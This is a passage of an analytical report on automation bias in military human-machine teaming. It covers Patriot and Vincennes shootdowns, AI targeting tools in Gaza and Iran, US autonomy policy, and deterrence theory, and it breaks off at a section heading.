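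According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had deteriorated. Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army trains its air-defence crews, spoke of their "absolute trust in automation".

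Laboratory studies usually treat automation bias as a tendency that people bring to the task, whereas the Patriot crews learned theirs from the Army. Some operators might have reported private doubts on a questionnaire, but the drills, evaluations and command climate all rewarded quick engagement.

Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. An investigator later told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. This account comes from Hawley himself, who has an interest in having been right, but a warning written 11 years before the event is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Hawley predicted the kind of error, but not when or how often it would happen.

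After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, went to the other extreme and barred them from firing even in self-defence without its specific authorisation. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to request authorisation, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the coalition, so the order caused no losses. This was still disuse, but it resulted from a headquarters decision rather than the crews' own level of trust. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

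### The *Vincennes*, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Their source, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

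The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that the Aegis combat system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to do that, and the radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. When the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, an operator on the *Vincennes* labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

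Aegis did record the aircraft's movements correctly, and the crew got them badly wrong.

| Around the time of launch | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by the ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Mode III only | Mode II, with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

The crew misidentified the airliner as an F-14 partly because of a machine's reading. An operator had aimed a friend-or-foe query at the Bandar Abbas area, and the device's range setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed that signal to the airliner and announced that it was an F-14. In this respect, the crew relied too much on the machine's reading.

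The altitude error is stranger, because the petty officer who kept announcing that the aircraft was diving had a console that showed it climbing. General George Crist of Central Command, citing Navy medical specialists, blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack stop noticing evidence that does not fit. The captain's main air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude.

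According to the inquiry, nobody weighed the system's altitude reading against other evidence and decided that Aegis was wrong, so algorithm aversion is a poor description. The crew mostly trusted each other and neglected to look at the system, rather than distrusting it. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

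Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft would have looked threatening anyway. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was heading towards it and ignoring its warnings. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent most of that time dealing with the boats.

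Two sailors on a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, recalled judging the contact to be an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims, and the ship's captain decided that it was no threat. That decision was easier on the *Sides*, partly because of where the aircraft would pass. Still, it suggests that a crew could read the situation correctly with the information available at the time.

### Do Army and Navy habits explain the difference?

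Patriot and Aegis have very similar operating modes, so comparing the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis might show how organisations influence reliance on automation. Kahn and colleagues argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the Army favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured those of its sailors.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Automatic engagement by default (2002) | Several qualified sailors identify each track and can do so by hand even in automatic mode |
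| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that friend-or-foe equipment may fail (1991 manual) |
| Place of decision | Two people in a van, linked to a battalion | A large team in the ship's combat information centre |
| Best-known failure | The crew believed a wrong label | The crew misreported correct data |

The contrast is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Navy manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* incident. The Navy may have written the warnings because of the incident, so they are weak evidence of how crews thought in 1988. Under the same manual, sailors who have little time and receive no correct reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy", and a Patriot crew following that rule would have fired on the Tornado.

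The missions also differed. Patriot crews were watching for ballistic missiles in skies full of friendly aircraft, while the *Vincennes* crew was watching for fighters near a hostile coast. Nobody can compare error rates from two Army shootdowns and one Navy shootdown without knowing how many contacts each service handled.

In December 2024, a US Navy ship made a mistake similar to Patriot's when it shot down a US Super Hornet over the Red Sea after taking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Both aviators ejected safely. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* mentions the case alongside those of 2003. The case would be strong evidence against a Navy habit of caution if the ship's crew accepted a wrong label from their system, but it would look more like the *Vincennes* case if they misread correct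 data.

In a test around 2006, the Army added a coordination centre to the Patriot battalion, similar in concept to the one on a Navy Aegis cruiser. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". His team had already warned that the crews' training was inadequate, so the test was not a fair trial of the centre, but it does suggest that copying another service's layout is not enough.

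A larger team does not automatically catch errors. Three other people on the *Vincennes* supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Rogers had also moved his most trusted air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in a post that should have provided a second check. According to Central Command, two batteries and a command centre near Karbala similarly repeated one mistake to each other.

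Organisational habits therefore explain how each crew failed better than they explain which service fails more often. The remedies also differed. After the *Vincennes*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control. Better displays make correct data harder to miss, and more control gives people more chances to stop a wrong engagement. But if operators get more control without better displays, they could replace the system's errors with their own by misreading correct data, as the *Vincennes* crew did.

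### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Air-defence crews must decide whether to fire on objects that may be about to hit them. Officers reviewing targets suggested by software usually have more time, at least in principle, because the person or building under review is not attacking them. Israel has used two such decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants.

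Early reports said that Lavender produced names and that officers spent only seconds on each before approving a strike, which would be a clear case of automation bias. The Israeli military denied that its review was cursory. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early reports were probably wrong on this point. They cite later reporting that the results reflected the level of confidence human commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

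The two explanations describe different faults. Suppose that software scores each name and that 90 per cent of the names above a certain score belong to combatants. A commander who approves strikes on 1,000 such people accepts that about 100 of them are not combatants. If the commander lowers the cut-off until only 80 per cent are combatants, the figure rises to 200 of every 1,000. An officer who knows these rates and approves the strikes anyway does not over-trust the software. The objection is to the number of non-combatant deaths the officer will tolerate, which training about automation bias would not change.

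Both explanations could be true, since a lower cut-off sends more wrong names to the reviewers and a hasty review lets more of them through. Kahn and colleagues make their point in a footnote without figures, so it should not settle the question. To do that, investigators would need to know how long each review took, how often reviewers rejected a name and how often those rejections were correct.

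### Maven in the war on Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System helps the US military identify targets using computer vision and other software. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues also credit it with making targeting 100 times faster. The staff reduction is also about a hundredfold, so both figures may describe the same gain.

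In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have chosen some of them before the war. For example, 20 people who divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked all 24 hours would have had almost half an hour for each.

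One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

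Of the three alleged causes, only over-reliance necessarily involves trust in a machine. If a database still listed the site as military, an analyst using it by hand could have chosen the same target. Ignored warnings might mean that officers preferred the software's recommendation to a colleague's doubts, or that nobody passed the doubts on. For over-reliance to be the cause, someone must have accepted Maven's output when a reasonable check would have revealed the school. Whether that happened depends on what Maven displayed, whether recent images were available and who looked at them.

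Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). Having a human make the final decision is little reassurance, because a human probably made it about the Tornado and certainly did about Flight 655.

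### The cases nobody investigates

Inquiries begin when a weapon kills the wrong people, so an investigator who reads only the friendly-fire files will see the harm done by trusting the system and miss the benefits. The Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had much the same training as those that engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas Patriot defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The habit of firing quickly and trusting the system may have contributed to both the successes and the deaths.

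The lack of data on near misses is a bigger gap. If Patriot's software labelled only two friendly aircraft as missiles during the whole war, crews fired on both and their oversight was worthless. If it mislabelled 200 and crews held fire on 198, they caught 99 per cent of the errors. Either case would produce the same two wrecks and the same two inquiries. The board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even 200 errors would have required only a very low error rate.

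Under-reliance is even harder to find. If a crew rejects a correct warning and a missile gets through, the loss can look like a success for the enemy. Even when investigators examine a failure to act, the lesson can make the next crew too quick to act. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, the US Navy issued new rules and stressed to its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. The *Vincennes* fired on Flight 655 the following year.

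Evidence from Ukraine might eventually fill some of these gaps, because its forces have used decision-support systems such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva throughout a long war. Kahn and colleagues describe these systems as combining sensor data and recommending actions. Their description shows that soldiers receive machine advice in combat, but not how often they follow it or how often it is wrong.

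Unlike investigators in most of the other inquiries, those in the *Vincennes* inquiry could use the ship's tapes to compare what each sailor reported with the data the system held at that moment. Armed forces could make the same comparison for ordinary watches on which nobody fired, and count how often crews believed a wrong label, overruled a correct one or caught a mistake in time.

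## Doctrine and policy documents on how far to trust autonomous functions

The Patriot crews of 2003 learned to trust their system from drills and procedures that other people had written. Official documents set out who must approve a weapon, what its operators must learn and which mode is the default. These choices strongly affect how far operators rely on the weapon, though the documents seldom state how much anyone should trust a machine.

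### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the appropriate level. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, according to Just Security.

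The Congressional Research Service interprets human judgment as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not as manual control. A commander who studies an area, limits the time and place of an attack and then releases a weapon that picks its own targets could meet this standard. The commander would then be deciding to trust the weapon before launch, and conditions may have changed by the time it fires.

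Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the policy before its 2023 revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the revision did not add it. The official may have been describing the military's practice, which it could change without violating the directive.

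The directive's more specific duties concern testing, interfaces and training.

| Duty | Required | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, with more tests after changes to the system | How often operators should catch the system's mistakes |
| Interface | Clear signs of what the operator must do, what the system will do and how to switch functions on and off | Whether the screen shows how likely a label is to be right |
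| Training | Certification of operators, and regular review of training and doctrine so that users understand the system's limits | Whether exercises include wrong advice |

These duties are meant to give the department "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, which is different from an operator's trust in a particular recommendation. The directive never mentions automation bias, although its definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. It also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". This wording evidently reflects a concern that a weapon can be too restricted to be useful, but the directive leaves others to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

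### Weapons that do not need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before approving fielding, the officials must verify that the interface, doctrine and training have proved adequate for people to exercise appropriate judgment. This check is the closest the directive comes to requiring a test of the person and the machine together.

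Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they select only equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit this description, so the review would not cover the type of weapon with the best-documented failures of human-machine teaming. Both kinds of weapon must still meet the testing and training requirements. Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive altogether if it does not count as part of a weapon system.

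These exemptions make sense if the main danger is a machine acting without a person, but less sense if it is a person approving whatever the machine recommends. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring targeting software under the same testing and training requirements as the weapons it directs.

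It is hard to tell how well the senior review works. As of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense, and the Pentagon told DefenseScoop in 2023 that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. A waiver removes the check on interfaces and training before fielding, but the separate testing rules still apply. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the provision.

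### The 2026 revision

The Pentagon does not seem to have changed the directive in 2025, since in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed January 2023 as the latest update. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new version by 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing it, because the law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of a change but not the public.

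The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI while also ensuring that systems are reliable and that people can monitor and correct them. It calls for a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from caution to speed. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the previous update, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

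Horowitz's argument is reasonable for failures that commanders can see in a trial, such as a drone that crashes. It is weaker for over-reliance, which may stay hidden until the system makes a serious mistake. Detecting over-reliance in advance takes careful testing, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

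### British, NATO and Chinese positions

Other forces use similar language. The Cove compares the American standard with those of Britain and NATO.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| British Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" |
| British policy *Ambitious, safe, responsible* | "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement" |
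| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |

The wording of the standards in the table is poor evidence that one force trusts its machines more than another. Taken literally, the British terms differ from each other as much as from the American one. Someone can oversee a weapon by watching a screen, whereas control suggests being able to change what the weapon does. But every standard depends on what is appropriate in the circumstances, so a British and an American officer could each follow their own rules and run the same weapon in either the same mode or different ones.

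China's position is easier to find in diplomatic papers than in guidance for its operators. In a 2018 position paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, China listed five basic characteristics of the weapons the talks should cover, including the absence of human control throughout the task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. Under that definition, an air-defence system with a working stop button would not count, even if its crew never pressed it. The paper offers some evidence of which weapons China was willing to see restricted, but almost none of how its crews learn to use the ones it has.

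### Automation bias in international texts

The American directive does not name automation bias, but Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that two international documents refer to it, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and the UN expert group's draft text.

The State Department issued the declaration in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. Under provision G, people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained to understand a system's capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to use it and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Including those who approve its use is sensible, because a commander can over-trust a system without operating it. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it gives no measure of whether the training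 has worked.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the UN group had a mandate to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The wording of its draft kept changing. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that some participants at a discussion in early 2026 complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. Those omissions matter because operators cannot match their trust to a system's reliability if nobody has established how reliable it is.

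The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted over 40 states supporting negotiations at the start of the March session and over 70 by the end. The group's chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described this as agreement on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use, while Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". Both can be right, since consensus lets any state block wording it dislikes.

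The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the treaty's Review Conference was responsible for the next step. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament gave the Review Conference's dates as 16 to 20 November 2026. States agreed in Geneva that month to start developing international rules. The Congressional Research Service reported that the US government did not support a ban as of March. The group's report covers only elements of a possible instrument, so it gives operators no new duties.

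### How attitudes could reach a procedure

Officers' attitudes to a machine could affect several decisions about its use. Those who write requirements choose what it must be able to do. Those who write procedures decide which mode is standard and how many checks a crew must make. Commanders can set the level of confidence at which they will act on its output. The directive makes the military services responsible for doctrine and training for the weapons they develop, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for joint doctrine. Commanders in the field report their needs through the chairman, which gives them a formal way to make their opinions known.

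There is some evidence that militaries' beliefs about autonomous functions shape their rules. The Army was satisfied with Patriot in 1991 and later cut its crews' training. The Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire after the deaths in 2003, and the sequence of events makes it fairly clear that distrust influenced that decision. Operating procedures also reportedly make Anduril's Altius drone depend on an operator's consent. That restriction could reflect distrust, but it could also reflect law, policy or a known technical weakness.

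The link between officers' survey answers and doctrine is only an inference. Senior officers at the war colleges were more favourable to AI under some form of regulation, and some of them may later write or approve such rules. Nobody has traced their answers to a particular requirement or default setting. Lawyers, budgets, manufacturers and elected officials also influence these documents, possibly in the opposite direction.

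Horowitz studied automation bias in the 2022 aircraft-identification experiment and was in charge of updating the directive at about the same time, but the finished directive does not use the term "automation bias". Its requirements for training and clear interfaces may reflect the same concern, but they could equally come from ordinary engineering practice.

### When a procedure orders too much trust

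It can be right for a procedure to keep people from interfering. Kahn gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, whose flight manual instructs them to try to "remain out of the loop" during a catapult launch while monitoring it closely. The computer merits trust in this task because it sets the aircraft's angle more accurately than a pilot can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But a good record of identifying targets in one place may not carry over to another, because the mix of aircraft changes and an enemy may try to deceive the sensors.

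Suppose testers try the hypothetical 95-per-cent-accurate classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, and find that a "hostile" label is right 95 per cent of the time. Relying on that figure, officers write a procedure that requires crews to fire on every track labelled hostile. On a quiet day, with 20 hostile tracks among 2,000, crews following the procedure would fire on 19 attackers and 99 harmless aircraft.

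The misuse in this example can happen without anyone having automation bias. The testers reported an accurate result, the officers used the best figure they had, and the crew followed an order, though they might suspect that most of the labels are wrong. If the crew had no authority to hold fire, neither a trust questionnaire nor training them to question the machine would prevent the misuse.

A better procedure might require a second, independent check before firing. Such a check might, for example, clear 90 per cent of the harmless tracks that the classifier has flagged, but also 5 per cent of the hostile ones.

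| | Few attackers (20 of 2,000) | Large raid (1,000 of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tracks spared by the check | 89 | 45 |
| Attackers let through by the check | 1 | 48 |
| Share of remaining "hostile" labels that are right | 65% | 99% |

The check is clearly worthwhile when attackers are few, unless a single missed attacker would be catastrophic. During a large raid, it lets through slightly more attackers than the number of harmless tracks it spares, and it also takes time. Neither procedure is right for both situations, so an organisation that fixes one default mode for a whole war will probably order too much trust at some times and too little at others.

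The directive partly addresses this by requiring the services to monitor changes in a weapon's design or environment that call for more testing. After a shift from massed raids to crowded civilian airspace, this monitoring would help much more if crews received a new procedure quickly than if the guidance took months to reach them.

### How good are the remedies?

Kahn and colleagues recommend reducing automation bias through training, design and better processes. Kahn's later article rightly argues that armed forces are well placed to do this, because they control how their people train and work far more than a company controls its customers. But the same control means that an institution that is wrong about a machine can spread its mistake to every crew, as the Army did when it taught its Patriot crews to fire quickly.

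Training has the widest support in these documents, but the evidence for it is suggestive at best. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, although selection or skill at the task could explain the difference. Training also has to match the weapon's current software and surroundings, because crews taught about a fault that engineers have since fixed could reject good advice.

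A clearer interface that shows what the system will do next could help a commander who has forgotten that a battery is in automatic mode, but it would not help a crew decide whether a particular label is right. For that, the display would need to show the evidence behind the label or a probability that accounts for local conditions. Even a well-designed probability could mislead if the underlying data were out of date.

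Requiring a human decision is the most popular safeguard, but also the easiest to overrate. Kahn considers it a source of false security, because human involvement does not ensure good judgment and can overload someone already under stress. This objection is strongest when the person sees only what the machine shows, has seconds to respond and expects punishment for refusing. Approval is then little more than a formality, although the Pentagon still holds the operator and the chain of command responsible for lawful use.

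Requiring human approval still has some value. If the weapon cannot fire without it, an operator who does nothing prevents a strike, and even a slow or distracted one gives the system more time to correct itself. The British inquiry thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but the same delay could be fatal against a ballistic missile. Human approval is most useful when the operator has time to look at other evidence and can realistically refuse.

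A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would add some of what is missing. As Liang describes it, systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets and let people intervene. The Pentagon would also have to store reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near-miss reports would be especially valuable because they could show how often operators correct a machine when no disaster follows. But crews may not report their own close calls honestly if commanders use the reports to punish them. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

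### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also plans to change who makes these decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, partly because the existing system for buying weapons was too slow for the technology, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Each military service will also set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

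An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners were to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the month. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers to the command.

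Dedicated careers could help operators calibrate their trust, because people who spend years with such systems would see more system failures than those on short postings. The Patriot crews' inexperience is a good argument for such careers. But specialists may become too attached to the equipment on which their promotion depends. The outcome probably depends on whether the military rewards officers for reporting a system's faults or only for getting it into service.

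The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces while "winning the cost exchange". The statement does not mention human judgment or testing, but mission statements are short and other rules would still apply. A greater concern is that the same organisation could both promote autonomous weapons and write the procedures for relying on them. The robotics command proposed in the Senate bill would develop doctrine, and Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities".

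The 2023 directive assigns no duties to such a command by name. It requires the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to certify operators and review their training, while other combatant commanders mainly have to use weapons in line with their testing, training and approval. If the new command takes over training and doctrine, the revised directive would need to give it those duties explicitly. Otherwise, the command could set the default modes while the services still had to certify that crews understand them.

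## Theories of how human-machine teaming affects deterrence

Human-machine teams deter an adversary only if the adversary believes that the teams work and that its opponent will use them. There is little historical evidence about either belief, so theorists mostly reason from older ideas about how governments make threats convincing.

These theories start from the premise that governments bluff. A government unwilling to fight gains as much from a successful threat as a willing one, so the target has reason to doubt both. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) described two kinds of costly signal that can set the willing government apart. The government can sink costs by paying in advance for something a bluffer would be reluctant to buy, such as a troop mobilisation. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public threat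 that voters will remember. Human-machine teaming makes force cheaper, which makes threats easier to carry out but can also make these signals less convincing.

### More forces, faster and for longer

The simplest argument for teaming is that it strengthens deterrence by denial. A defender whose weapons need few people can put more weapons in an attacker's path, replace losses and keep up patrols for months. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, count sustained, low-cost operations among the most important reasons why autonomous weapons make threats cheaper to carry out. An adversary then has less reason to try to outlast the defender's patience.

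Speed is another advantage. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) explains that a weapon without a link to an operator avoids the delay between command and response and has no link for an enemy to jam. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues that speed also strengthens threats of punishment, because the target has less chance of stopping the strike.

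Attackers can buy cheap, fast weapons too. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, argue that autonomous weapons encourage surprise attacks because they spare the attacker's soldiers, cost little and can swarm a target from many directions at once. Which side gains more may depend on how many weapons each has. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe built a formal model of cyberweapons in which investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. Grauer (2020) notes in *Article Review 137* that drone swarms could follow the same pattern. If they do, deterrence by denial would be weakest early in a build-up.

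Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) takes a position between these two. According to Grauer, Horowitz argues that the speed of autonomous weapons could encourage a first strike, but that doubt could discourage one, because a government may not trust its own weapons to work and cannot know how the adversary's weapons are programmed to respond. Testing and experience would reduce this doubt, so the restraint may not last.

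### Threats that are cheap to carry out

Sterbenz and Trager use a condition to work out when cheap weapons make a threat believable. A state is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* > 0, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of what it would win and *c* is the cost of the war.

Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of winning something worth 10, so its expected gain from fighting is 9. If a campaign with crewed aircraft would cost 12, the state would lose 3 by fighting, and its threat to fight would be a bluff. If drones cut the cost to 3, it would gain 6, and the threat would be genuine. A weak opponent that can see the drones at its border has good reason to believe the threat, even though sending them cost very little.

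If the opponent has missiles that would do damage worth 50 to the state's cities, drones reduce the state's losses from war only from 62 to 53, so it is still unwilling to fight. Sterbenz and Trager conclude that autonomous weapons make threats against weak opponents more credible but change little between equals. Against a strong opponent, a state still needs to signal its resolve through sacrifices or risks, such as putting its own soldiers in danger.

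Sterbenz and Trager describe the political scientist Amy Zegart as arguing that low costs of war replace traditional costly signals as the source of credibility. They reply that states will still send such signals, but that smaller ones will be enough when the costs of war are low.

When threats are easy to carry out, Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states to make them over minor issues that they would once have ignored. They also expect these states to rely more on their reputation for following through, which makes it harder for either side to back down. Even against weak opponents, a state could therefore make more credible threats and still fight more often.

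### Soldiers who can die

Some troops, known as a tripwire, deter an invasion by being in danger. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a small US force on an ally's soil cannot stop an invasion but can die "heroically, dramatically", after which the US government could hardly stay out of the war.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines Congress pressing the Pentagon to replace American troops on the border between North and South Korea with robotic sentries. The sentries might fight just as well, but an American president could let North Korea destroy them without responding and suffer little political damage. South Korea might therefore doubt the American commitment and build up its own forces, possibly including nuclear weapons.

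Leys compares two incidents from 2016 to show how differently the public reacts to the capture of people and of drones. Iran's detention of ten US sailors in January caused an outcry, while China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone in December drew a muted response. The comparison is suggestive, but the incidents also involved different countries, and the drone was unarmed.

The tripwire argument is compatible with the argument that cheap weapons make threats credible, because the two are about machines in different places. Machines in the force that would come to an ally's rescue make it easier for a government to respond to an attack, while replacing the soldiers on the border with machines makes it easier to stay out. A government could get the first effect without the second by keeping its soldiers where they are and adding machines to support them. Leys thinks this might make a commitment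 slightly more credible, because it improves the force and shows that the ally matters. Sterbenz and Trager add that as machines make casualties rarer, a willingness to risk soldiers' lives will become an even stronger signal.

### Commitments that are hard to reverse

A government can also use the machine itself to give up its own option to back down. Schelling's standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, because the other driver is the only one left who can prevent a crash.

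*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) applies this idea to nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe, since carrying them out would invite destruction. Leaders can make a public threat, put forces on alert or delegate the launch decision to officers, but each option still leaves a person who might refuse to launch. A computer programmed to launch under certain conditions does not weigh the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems incredibly dangerous and do not recommend them. Their survey experiments in Britain gave the theory some support, though not consistently.

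Even an automated system leaves some choices to people, who must design it and switch it on and may be able to override it. The Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is a partial example. By most accounts, if its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it could not reach the leadership, it gave launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. It therefore ensured that someone could retaliate, but left the decision to those officers.

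Leys considers a stricter version for Korea, in which American machines would attack automatically once enough North Korean troops had crossed the border. The machines would have to cut their own communications as soon as the attack was triggered, to convince South Korea that Washington would not call it off. A software fault or a large military exercise could then start a war that nobody could stop. This problem is hard to fix because a reliable way to correct the machines' mistakes would also let the president back down.

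Many leaders may not want this kind of commitment. Horowitz's more recent article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), points out that leaders usually try to keep control of escalation and avoid limiting their own choices. It argues that the more confident states are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the fewer risks they will take with AI in their nuclear forces. If so, the states most likely to automate their threats are those that already fear a disarming first strike, and they may be the quickest to act on a false alarm.

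### What an adversary can see

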